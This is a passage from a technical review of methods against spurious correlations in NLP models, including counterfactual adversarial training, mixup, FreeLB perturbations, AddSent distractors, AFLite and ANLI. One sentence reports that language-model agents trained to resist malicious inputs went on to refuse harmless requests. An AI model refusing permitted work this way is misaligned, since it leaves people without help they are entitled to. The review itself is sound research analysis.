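x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, blending a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog gives a picture labeled "70% cat, 30% dog". Training on such blends tends to make the network's predictions change gradually between examples, which makes them less erratic on new inputs.

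*MixText* (2020) mixes the hidden states of two texts, the vectors that a network computes for the words of a text in each layer. Words themselves can't be averaged like pixels because there are no intermediate values between them, such as 70% "dull" and 30% "gripping". The lower layers process the two texts separately, *MixText* averages their hidden states at one layer, and the upper layers process the result.

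CAT mixes hidden states too, but without mixing the labels. If hᵢ is the hidden state of the original example and hⱼ that of a random partner from the training set, the mixed state is

h̃ = λhⱼ + (1 − λ)hᵢ

In this formula λ is the partner's share, so 0 leaves the original unchanged and 1 replaces it completely. Wang and colleagues call this step CMIX. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, they mix at layer 8, 9 or 10, picking one at random for each batch.

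The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Warm up with ordinary training, for one pass through the data in classification tasks.
2. Take a batch of examples, give each one a random partner and a random λ, and mix their hidden states.
3. Adjust each λ to make the mixed state a better counterfactual, which should be close to the original but have a different predicted label.
4. Compare the model's confidence on the original and on the mixed state. Use the ratio to weight the original's loss, and update the model.
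5. Update the model again with the ordinary, unweighted loss on the same originals, then return to step 2.

For classification, the initial λ is drawn from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.3, which puts more than half of the values within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. The paper's appendix suggests choosing a distribution with a mean near 1 so that the search starts close to the original, but with the mixing formula above, a λ near 1 starts it close to the partner. The advice fits the mixup formula, where λ is the share of the first example. This inconsistency does not affect the reported classification results, which use a symmetric distribution, but it leaves unclear which starting point Wang and colleagues found to work better on small datasets.

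### Adjusting the mixing weight

Step 3 maximizes what the paper calls the counterfactual adversarial loss:

−‖λ‖ + γL(M(h̃), y) + ηΦ(M(h̃))

M(h̃) is the model's prediction for the mixed state, and y is the original's label. λ is a single number between 0 and 1, so ‖λ‖ equals λ, and the term −‖λ‖ favors mixed states close to the original. L is the usual loss measured against the original label, so increasing it moves the prediction away from that label. Φ is the probability of the model's top label, whichever label that is, and favors confident predictions. The constants γ and η set the balance among these terms. For classification, Wang and colleagues set them to 10 and 20 and adjusted λ in three gradient steps.

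The search covers only the line between two examples, unlike methods such as FreeLB, which perturb a text's word embeddings in any direction. The table shows a hypothetical example in which a positive review is paired with a negative one.

| λ | Probability of "positive" | −λ | 10 × loss | 20 × top probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.3 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
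| 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.6 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 48.0 |

The best counterfactual by the intended definition is the one at λ = 0.6, which has already flipped the prediction confidently. But replacing the review completely scores better under the objective, because moving λ from 0 to 1 adds a penalty of only one point, and a rise of five percentage points in the top probability is enough to offset it.

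A more serious problem arises at λ = 0.3, where the model still predicts "positive". The total rises from there in both directions, and gradient steps follow the local slope. Let p be the probability of the correct label. While p is above one half, it is also the top probability, so the loss and confidence terms sum to −10 ln p + 20p. The derivative of this sum with respect to p is 20 − 10/p, which is positive for p above one half. Small steps up this slope therefore make the mixed state look more like its original label, and they move it away from that label only after the prediction has flipped.

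Wang and colleagues kept η at twice γ throughout their search, so the threshold was always one half. With two labels, the adjustment mostly makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicted for the mixed state, unless a large step crosses the decision boundary. With three or more labels, the correct label can also rank first with a probability below one half, and in that range the loss term dominates as intended.

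They also plotted how the representations moved while BERT trained on SNLI. The mixed representations were entangled with the originals at first, then gathered at the boundary between labels, and moved back towards the originals in the last epochs. Wang and colleagues take this last stage as a sign that the counterfactuals had become minimal changes that still led to different labels. But the confidence term would also move mixed representations back towards their originals if their labels had not flipped, and the plot does not show which labels the model predicted, because its colours only separate originals from mixed representations.

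Many pairs have no suitable counterfactual. In a balanced two-label dataset such as IMDB, about half of random partners share the original's label, and there may be no point between two positive reviews that the model would classify as negative. Wang and colleagues argue that in such cases the weight in the next step is close to 1, so the method falls back to ordinary training and does no harm.

### Weighting the original example

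In step 4, the mixed state affects training only through a weight on the original's loss:

w = Φ(M(h)) / Φ(M(h̃))

The weighted loss is w × L(M(h), y), where h is the original's hidden state. The weight w is above 1 when the model's top probability is higher on the original than on the counterfactual, and below 1 when it is lower. For example, top probabilities of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the counterfactual give a weight of 1.5, while 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.56.

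A confident flip in the model's prediction has no effect on the weight. If the model assigns 95% probability to positive for the original and 95% to negative for the counterfactual, the weight is 1, just as it would be if the mixture had changed nothing. Step 4 therefore amounts to ordinary training when step 3 finds the ideal counterfactual it is supposed to find.

Wang and colleagues bound the weight for numerical stability, because a tiny denominator would make it very large. This cannot happen in classification, where the top probability among C labels is at least 1/C, so the weight always lies between 1/C and C. That range is 1/2 to 2 for IMDB, 1/3 to 3 for SNLI, and 0.1 to 10 for the ten topics of Yahoo! Answers, so the bounds they used for classification, 0 and 10, never change the weight. Bounds matter in question answering, where the model spreads its probability over hundreds of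 positions in a passage.

According to the paper, this weighting discourages over-confidence on the originals and penalizes counterfactuals on which the model has low confidence. But if the update treats the weight as a fixed number, it has the opposite effect on a correctly classified original. For example, if the model's confidence is 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the counterfactual, the update pushes the model towards greater confidence on the original 1.5 times as strongly as usual.

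The alternative is to let gradients flow through the weight, so that the model can also lower the loss by changing the ratio. When the correct label is on top with probability p, the weighted loss is then

−p ln p / Φ(M(h̃))

Compared with a fixed weight, letting gradients through the numerator multiplies the gradient on the original by 1 + ln p, which is 0.89 at p = 0.9 and 0.31 at p = 0.5. A confident original still moves towards greater confidence, only slightly more slowly, while an uncertain one loses most of its gradient. The description is accurate for confident mistakes. If the model gives 90% to the wrong one of two labels, letting gradients through the numerator makes the correction about a quarter stronger. Gradients through the denominator would also train the model to be more confident about the mixed state, but in whichever label it already favours.

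The paper doesn't specify which version the experiments used. It links to a code repository, where Wang wrote in July 2023 that the code was still under revision. If the weight was fixed, CAT never trains the model on the mixed states and instead reweights ordinary examples by a measure of relative confidence.

### Where the weight comes from

Wang and colleagues derive the weight from importance sampling, which estimates an average in one population from a sample of another. Suppose half of a town's households rent their homes, but 80% of those that answered a survey are renters. Weighting each renter by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each owner by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 restores the correct balance.

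In CAT, the two populations are the labels that would go with the original and those that would go with the counterfactual. Writing L(y) for the loss on the original if its label were y, the identity is

Σ P(y|h) L(y) = Σ P(y|h̃) [P(y|h) / P(y|h̃)] L(y)

where the sums run over the labels y. The identity is correct, because P(y|h̃) cancels. For the same reason it cannot remove a shortcut. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected loss in a different form, so a model that minimized it exactly would use the cue just as much as a model with ordinary training. If CAT does weaken shortcuts, it must do so through the ways in which it departs from the identity.

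CAT departs from the identity in two ways. First, the identity requires labels drawn from the counterfactual's label distribution, but the training labels belong to the originals. These labels already have the right distribution for estimating the ordinary loss, so weighting them introduces an error instead of correcting one. Second, CAT replaces the two probabilities of the same label with two top probabilities, which may belong to different labels. In the case with a weight of 0.56, if there are two labels and the counterfactual has flipped the prediction, the correct label has a probability of 0.5 on the original and 0.1 on the counterfactual. The identity would multiply the loss by 5, but CAT cuts it almost in half.

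The weight could still be a useful heuristic. Its support would have to come from experiments, since the derivation provides none.

### Is mixing an intervention?

The causal argument for CAT is that it approximates the intervention do(X), which removes the confounder's influence on X. Wang and colleagues argue that mixing in a random partner makes the representation independent of the confounder.

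The partner comes from the same biased training set, however, and the original keeps a share of 1 − λ. Let a be any feature of the representation, such as the strength of the reviewer's praise, and b any other, such as the presence of an actor's name. If the two examples are drawn independently and λ is chosen without regard to them,

Cov(ã, b̃) = [λ² + (1 − λ)²] Cov(a, b)

The variances of a and b shrink by the same factor, so the correlation between them is unchanged. Mixing random pairs preserves every linear correlation in the representation, including the spurious ones.

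Adjusting λ afterwards cannot separate the cue from the content either, because it moves all features along the same line. Suppose a name agrees with the label in 95% of the training reviews. In 90.5% of pairs with opposite labels, the name then changes along with the opinion. If the model already relies on the name, a mixture may flip its prediction mainly by changing the name. A label-flipping edit is supposed to keep the name the same in every pair.

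Other methods intervene on chosen parts of a representation. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses interchange interventions, in which researchers run a model on one input, record the values of particular internal variables, and insert those values while the model processes another input. Because researchers choose the variables in advance, they can attribute any change in the output to those variables. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes interventions that erase the directions in which a representation encodes a concept such as gender, and others that steer the representation towards a different class. Both kinds of concept intervention require someone to name the concept, but CAT does not.

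That paper also turns the altered representation back into text, so that people can read what changed. A mixture in CAT has no such text, and nobody can judge its correct label. Wang and colleagues start by asking what minimal intervention would change the *model's output*, whereas a label-flipping edit changes the *correct label*. These changes can be very different for a model that relies on a shortcut.

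### Accuracy with little data

Wang and colleagues tested CAT on classification, natural language inference and question answering, mostly with small training sets. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy (%) by number of training examples per class. TMix is the mixing method from *MixText*, and "CAT without adjustment" leaves λ at its random starting value.

| Training | SNLI, 10 | SNLI, 50 | SNLI, 250 | SNLI, 1,000 | IMDB, 10 | IMDB, 1,000 |
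|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.7 | 57.6 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 73.3 | 85.9 |
| TMix | 43.9 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 85.9 |
| CAT without adjustment | 44.4 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 77.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| CAT | 46.2 | 60.3 | 72.1 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 86.1 |

CAT scored highest in every column, and adjusting λ helped. On SNLI, its advantage over ordinary training fell from 3.6 points with 10 examples per class to 1.0 with 1,000. Wang and colleagues link this to spurious correlations, which they expect to do more harm in small datasets. But a technique that only reduces overfitting would show the same pattern, as TMix does to a lesser extent.

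The test sets were random samples of 2,000 ordinary examples. A model that stopped using a cue would tend to do worse on them, as the earlier results for the name-only and content-only models showed. Higher accuracy here means that CAT makes better use of scarce data, but it is little evidence of whether the model relies on shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues also made IMDB harder by removing the attention mask, which makes BERT ignore the padding after a short text. CAT's gain with 10 examples per class rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. From this they conclude that CAT helps most on challenging tasks where spurious bias is serious. However, removing the mask makes the task harder without adding a spurious correlation.

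For question answering, they used SQuAD 1.1, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They mixed only the parts of the passage outside the answer, which gave the best and most consistent results of four options. Because this leaves the question and answer in place, the correct answer should usually stay the same, so these mixtures are more like label-preserving changes than label-flipping ones. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

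| Training | 1/20 of the data | 1/10 | 1/5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 51.8 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.8 |
| CAT without adjustment | 63.9 | 69.4 | 74.1 | not reported |
| CAT | 62.7 | 69.5 | 74.3 | 81.8 |

CAT's largest gain in exact match was 10.9 points, using 5% of the data. This gain was slightly larger without the adversarial adjustment, so the search for counterfactuals cannot have produced it.

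Part of CAT's gain may come from extra updates. After a warm-up period, CAT updates the model twice on each batch, while ordinary training updates it once. All question-answering models were trained for two passes through the data, whatever its size. A twentieth of SQuAD is about 5,000 questions, so in batches of 12 the ordinary model received only about 830 updates and was probably undertrained. With the full dataset, where undertraining is much less likely, the gain was one point. The paper doesn't include a baseline with the same number of updates as CAT, which would show how much the extra updates contributed.

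### The "on a bench" test

Only one experiment tests a shortcut directly. Wang and colleagues selected 200 SNLI pairs containing the phrase "on a bench", 100 for training and 100 for testing. The phrase has no bearing on whether one sentence entails another.

| Correct label | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 10 | 40 |
| Contradiction | 80 | 20 |
| Neutral | 10 | 40 |

BERT-base scored 0.35 after ordinary training and 0.48 with CAT. Always answering "contradiction" would score 0.20, and random guessing about 0.33. The improvement amounts to only 13 more correct answers. If the two scores were independent, equally good models would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. Comparing the answers pair by pair could give stronger evidence, but the paper reports only the totals. It also doesn't report the variation between training runs, which can be large with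 100 examples.

A deeper flaw in the design is that every pair in both sets, as the paper describes them, contains the phrase "on a bench". The phrase therefore does not distinguish contradictions from other pairs in the training set, and a model could learn that four in five answers are "contradiction" without using the phrase at all. CAT may have made BERT less dependent on how common each label was. That would be useful, but giving the rare labels more weight might have had the same effect.

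A better training set would also include pairs that lack the phrase and have evenly distributed labels. Researchers could then add the phrase to new test pairs and see whether the predictions change. Wang and colleagues mention a more specific cue, "a man sits on a bench", which always appeared with the contradiction label in training but with entailment or neutral in 83% of its test cases. They don't report accuracy separately for those cases.

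### Tuning and instability

CAT adds many settings to ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over eight values for the Beta distribution, four numbers of adjustment steps and four step sizes, which give at least 128 combinations. They also tuned γ, the bounds on the weight and the choice of layers. The paper describes a test set for each task but no separate validation set, and it compares layers by their test accuracy on Yahoo! Answers. For the other three models, it reports the best of several combinations of layers.

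Picking the best of many settings inflates the score, as it does with random seeds. If chance alone gives each setting's score a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will score about 1.9 points too high on average. Most of CAT's gains with 250 or more examples per class are no larger than that. The gains on SNLI with very little data are harder to attribute to this effect, since CAT led at all four training set sizes with BERT-base.

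Larger models were less stable. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large sometimes crashed during long training, so Wang and colleagues used smaller learning rates, tighter bounds on the weight and longer warm-ups. They averaged each experiment over three to five runs, after removing outliers for the large models. Even so, CAT lowered BERT-large's accuracy on IMDB with 10 examples per class from 76.5% to 75.1%, and its exact match on a fifth of SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, from 71.3% to 69.3%. In question answering, training also had trouble converging when the lower bound on the weight was near zero.

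### Later methods

Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison with CAT, so the evidence on it comes from the original experiments. Luu and Inoue (2023), in *CAT*, use the same name for a different method. They replace important words in a text with similar ones until the model's prediction changes, keep the original label, and train on the result. This raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS only from 73.1% to 73.8%. Luu and Inoue did not compare the two methods.

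One way to repair the mixing step is to choose deliberately which examples to mix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called LISA. Ordinary mixup may fail to cancel a spurious correlation, so LISA mixes examples that share a label but differ in the cue, or that share the cue but differ in label. Suppose LISA pairs each positive review that names an actor with a positive review that does not, and pairs the negative reviews in the same way. If λ is distributed symmetrically around one half, the name's average strength in the mixtures is 0.5 for both labels, so the name no longer predicts the label.

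On CivilComments, Yao and colleagues used LISA to mix comments that had the same label but mentioned different identity groups. This raised DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for giving rare groups more weight, but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. The result is much better evidence about shortcuts than the "on a bench" test, but LISA requires the cue to be known for every training example, a requirement CAT was designed to avoid.

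Other researchers are trying to find the cue automatically. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that removes spurious correlations but keeps the underlying factors in the model. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks.

A different approach is to label the counterfactuals and train on them directly. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi et al., 2025) first trains an ordinary image classifier. For each training image, it picks a random target label and searches for a small change that makes the classifier predict it. The search also favours changes that affect few pixels and make the image more typical of the target class, according to an estimate of that class's distribution. It then trains a new network on the altered images,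 labelled with the target class even where a person would still see the original one.

Because the targets are random, the original picture, including its background, no longer predicts the label. The new network can therefore learn only from what the changes added, even though the labels seem wrong. Sadiku and colleagues tested the network on ordinary images from WaterBirds, a set of photos in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land.

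| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial changes (three methods) | 86.0–88.6% | 56.6–63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Only training on the plausible counterfactuals did better than ordinary training in the worst group, even though the network never saw an unaltered photo with its usual label. The reason is unclear. The classifier that guided the changes had itself learned the background cue, and water is typical of water birds in the training data, so the search could have added watery backgrounds as easily as beaks. Sadiku and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. On their second dataset, of large dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, they do not report an advantage over ordinary training.

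They tested the method only on images and synthetic vectors. They suggest extending it to language models, but a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount, which is the difficulty that led Wang and colleagues to mix hidden states.

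## Adversarial perturbations and adversarially collected data

CAT changes a text gradually by mixing hidden states. Another way to do this is to shift the text's word embeddings, the vectors that a network looks up for each word as its first step. The network can process a slightly shifted embedding even though it matches no word. Adversarial training searches for the small shift that most increases the model's loss on a training example, then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. A related approach uses whole texts that people or programs write or select because a model gets them wrong.

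### The min-max objective

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the objective as

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

where X is the text's embeddings, y its label, θ the model's weights, δ the perturbation and ε its maximum length. E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum finds the worst perturbation for the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. With ε at zero, this is empirical risk minimisation.

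Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, approximate it with one step:

r = ε g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. If g is (3, 4) and ε is 0.5, the perturbation r is (0.3, 0.4). A network could escape the pressure by making its embeddings so long that a shift of ε hardly matters, so Miyato and colleagues rescale them to a fixed mean and variance.

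Training with adversarial perturbations to word embeddings lowered a recurrent network's error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations only lowered it to 7.20%, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space barely affects the loss. A variant that compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation needs no labels, and training it with extra unlabelled reviews lowered the error rate to 5.91%. Miyato and colleagues present the method purely as a way to reduce overfitting, since a real attacker can change words but normally has no access to embeddings.

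FreeLB takes several smaller steps:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ. One backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient g for δ.
3. Save the weight gradient, and move δ uphill to δ + αg/‖g‖, where α is the step size. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K weight gradients, then update the weights once with their average.

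Older multi-step methods train only on the final perturbation, while FreeLB also uses the weight gradients from the earlier steps. It raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. In image classification, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

### When a small change alters the label

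The objective keeps the label y for every perturbed input, which is valid only if no shift shorter than ε changes the correct label. Zhu and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. Label-flipping edits, by contrast, are based on the idea that a small change in the right place must alter the prediction. Wang and colleagues designed CAT's adversarial step to search for such a change.

A model trained only to ignore small changes can learn to ignore changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this fault excessive invariance and reports it in ordinary networks too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why adversarial training can make it worse. Suppose a model is trained to ignore changes up to size ε, and ε* is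 the size of the smallest change that would make people label an input differently. If ε is larger than ε*, a model that ignores every change up to ε has to give the same label to two inputs that people label differently. If ε is smaller than ε*, the model may still be fooled by changes larger than ε that wouldn't alter the label people give.

A better measure of distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. Such a measure would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, so one could classify any input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

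They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A program changed a small number of pixels in each of 100 digits, and in 55 cases at least 70% of human raters agreed on a new label. These successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average. On digits whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist perturbations agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Another network had a valid mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy, measured against the original labels, under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. But it agreed with people on only 12% of 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit.

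Word embeddings have the same problem. In the network that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial training, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", closer than "excellent". Any distance from "good" large enough to reach "excellent" therefore also reaches "bad". But embeddings, unlike pixels, can move during training, and adversarial training separated these two opposites better, moving "bad" down to 19th place.

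Experiments with whole words are less reassuring. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) attacked MNLI models in two ways. A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with similar ones changes the prediction, and an antonym attack succeeds if replacing one word with its opposite leaves the prediction unchanged. In one example, BERT was 99.5% confident that a premise about employers entailed a hypothesis about an employee. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

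| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T (adversarial synonym swaps) | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced adversarial training | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but made the models clearly worse on antonyms. A2T had almost no effect on antonyms, so this trade-off does not always occur. Part of SAFER's problem may come from its synonym lists, which Chen and colleagues built from nearby word vectors. If a list includes an antonym, training teaches the model to ignore a real change of meaning.

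Their balanced method pulls a text's representation towards its synonym version and pushes it away from its antonym version, much as SALAD does with its two kinds of variant. It cut antonym errors by about 40% and was still more robust to synonym swaps than ordinary training. However, both training and testing used antonym swaps. Joshi and He found that training on one type of label-flipping edit can make a model worse at others, and this experiment does not measure that effect.

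### Can adversarial training strengthen a shortcut?

A small perturbation leaves the cue in the text. If an actor's name appears with praise in the training reviews, it still does after every embedding has moved slightly, so the objective does not push the model to stop relying on the name. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that the objective can even increase the model's reliance on the cue.

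Suppose a content feature and a cue both equal 1 in a positive review. One model gives the content feature a weight of 1 and ignores the cue. Another gives each a weight of 0.5. Both models score the review at 1, but an adversary may be able to lower one score more than the other, depending on how the perturbation limit ε is measured.

| Limit on the perturbation | Content only | Content and cue |
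|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁: sum of all changes | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ₂: Euclidean length | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞: largest single change | ε | ε |

Under the first two limits, an adversary attacking the second model has to divide its perturbation between two features, so using the cue makes the score harder to shift. The third limit lets the adversary change both features by the full ε, so the advantage disappears. It returns if the cue has larger values than the content. With a cue value of 3, a weight of one third gives a score of 1, and the adversary can lower that score by only ε/3.

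Moayeri and colleagues derive the general result for linear regression on normally distributed data. The adversarial loss is

σ² + 1.6εσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and ‖θ‖ measures the weights by how far an adversary can shift the output per unit of ε. In their set-up the content fully determines the output apart from noise, so ordinary training (ε = 0) gives the cue no weight. With a positive ε, the model accepts a slightly larger error in exchange for a smaller ‖θ‖, which it can get by spreading weight over correlated features, including the cue.

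They then tested 20 image classifiers, each adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ limit on the perturbations and one of five values of ε. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, from either the same class or random classes, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. The drop was larger than for ordinary models in nine of the ten ℓ₂ classifiers but only five of the ten ℓ∞ ones. The ResNet50 with the largest ℓ₂ limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinarily trained ResNet50. On the Waterbirds photos, all ten ℓ₂ classifiers and six of the ℓ∞ ones had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary models.

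Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate in general, which could explain some of these gaps. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested them on two other datasets. Accuracy fell in proportion to the drop in ordinary accuracy on images with added blur and noise, which leave backgrounds in place. It fell more than proportionally on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and this supports the explanation that the classifiers relied more on background and other context.

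All of these experiments used images. No one seems to have run the equivalent on text, by planting a cue in the training data and then testing on a split where the cue is reversed. Such an experiment would matter because FreeLB and the method of Miyato and colleagues both limit perturbations by Euclidean length, the measure with the clearest effect on images.

The closest evidence on text is indirect. *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary BERT with FreeLB and the similar method SMART. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. The last row shows BERT with randomly masked attention, which blocks some connections between words during training. The figures are accuracy percentages.

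| Training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| FreeLB | 86.3 | 39.6 |
| SMART | 85.8 | 38.2 |
| Random masking | 86.1 | 40.5 |

The gains on PAWS-QQP seem to show that the models rely less on word overlap, but random masking did just as well without an adversary. The models also appear to have trained on pairs of this type, since BERT did far worse without them in Tu and colleagues' experiments. The comparison therefore shows how well each method learns from counterexamples, but provides little evidence about what happens when all the training examples fit the shortcut.

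Another result also suggests that the adversary may be unnecessary. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on judging an argument's logic separately from its content, added FreeLB to a model that already had other debiasing terms. The model scored 57.53, the same as with a loss that rewards consistent predictions, and the team dropped FreeLB to save training time.

### Distracting sentences

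Adversarial text can also be readable. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and added a final sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered "Jeff Dean".

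The procedure, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model and keeps the most damaging one. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when a random sentence from the approved set was added. Jia and Liang call the models overstable because they treated a sentence about different people and numbers as if it answered the question, which is another example of excessive invariance.

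Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF, a 2016 model, with a distracting sentence for each training question. This seemed to fix the problem until they tested the model with different fake answers and put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage (the last test in the table).

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
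| AddSent with new fake answers, at the start | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The remedy created new spurious correlations because the last sentence in the added training data never contained the answer. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reports that a later version, AddSent-Diverse, generates more varied sentences to prevent this.

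Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report a similar fault in language-model agents. After training to resist malicious inputs, several agents reacted to surface triggers and refused harmless requests, although one of the defences barely reduced the number of tasks completed.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Instead of writing hard examples, a program can delete easy ones. The best-known method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset about what an ambiguous word refers to. It rests on the idea that an example is suspect if a very simple classifier can get it right:

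1. Fine-tune an encoder on a small part of the data, use it to turn each remaining example into a vector, and then leave it unchanged. For WinoGrande, this meant training RoBERTa on 6,000 examples, which the researchers then discarded, and computing vectors for the other 47,000.
2. Train many linear classifiers on random subsets of the vectors. Each classifier predicts the labels of the examples it did not see.
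3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, and repeat until too few score above a threshold.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies the method to questions about the order of events. It uses 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8, so it removes an example that nine out of ten classifiers get right.

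AFLite does not require researchers to identify a spurious cue in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that it removes examples with previously unknown biases, whereas earlier methods for natural language inference targeted only known ones.

Filtering in rounds can remove a spurious correlation that a single pass would reverse. Suppose that an actor's name agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 reviews and that the linear classifiers use only the name. Deleting every easy review in one pass would leave only the 50 exceptions, in which the name perfectly predicts the opposite label. Deleting 100 per round would leave 50 reviews that fit the pattern and the 50 exceptions after nine rounds. The name would then no longer predict the label, so the scores would fall to about one half and the filtering would stop, but 90% of the data would be gone. Real classifiers also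 use label-relevant words, so AFLite will delete some reviews only because they express their verdict plainly.

### People writing against a model

In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people write the adversarial examples. As *Lost in Inference* describes the procedure, a writer receives a premise and a target label and tries to write a hypothesis that the model will misclassify. If the model gets it wrong, one or more other people check the label in case the writer made the mistake. Each of the three rounds uses a stronger model, trained on examples from the round before, and the third also has more varied premises.

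ANLI is hard even for models trained on it. Wu and colleagues trained BERT on ANLI's training data, and it scored 48.0% on the test questions, where guessing would give about 33%. DeBERTa-large, a much stronger encoder, reached 57.6%. *SMART* (2019) reports that perturbing embeddings raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 5.2 points, to 57.1%, when both versions were trained only on ANLI.

Critics often object that adversarially collected data reflect the weaknesses of one particular model. If that model answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words, annotators can fool it most easily by writing sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment. A dataset full of these pairs would teach the next model the reverse rule. The examples might also be no harder than ordinary ones for a model with different weaknesses, which would make the dataset a poor test of that model.

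Jia and Liang's experiments suggest that the strength of this objection depends on how the adversary works. BiDAF scored 45.7 with one distracting sentence picked at random, 34.3 with the sentence that was worst for BiDAF itself, and 40.3 with the sentence that was worst for a different model, Match-LSTM, so about half of the extra difficulty carried over. They also tested meaningless strings of words. Strings chosen against BiDAF cut its score to 4.8, but those chosen against Match-LSTM left it at 57.1. The grammatical sentences seem to exploit a weakness that the models share, while the meaningless strings mostly exploit the quirks of one model.

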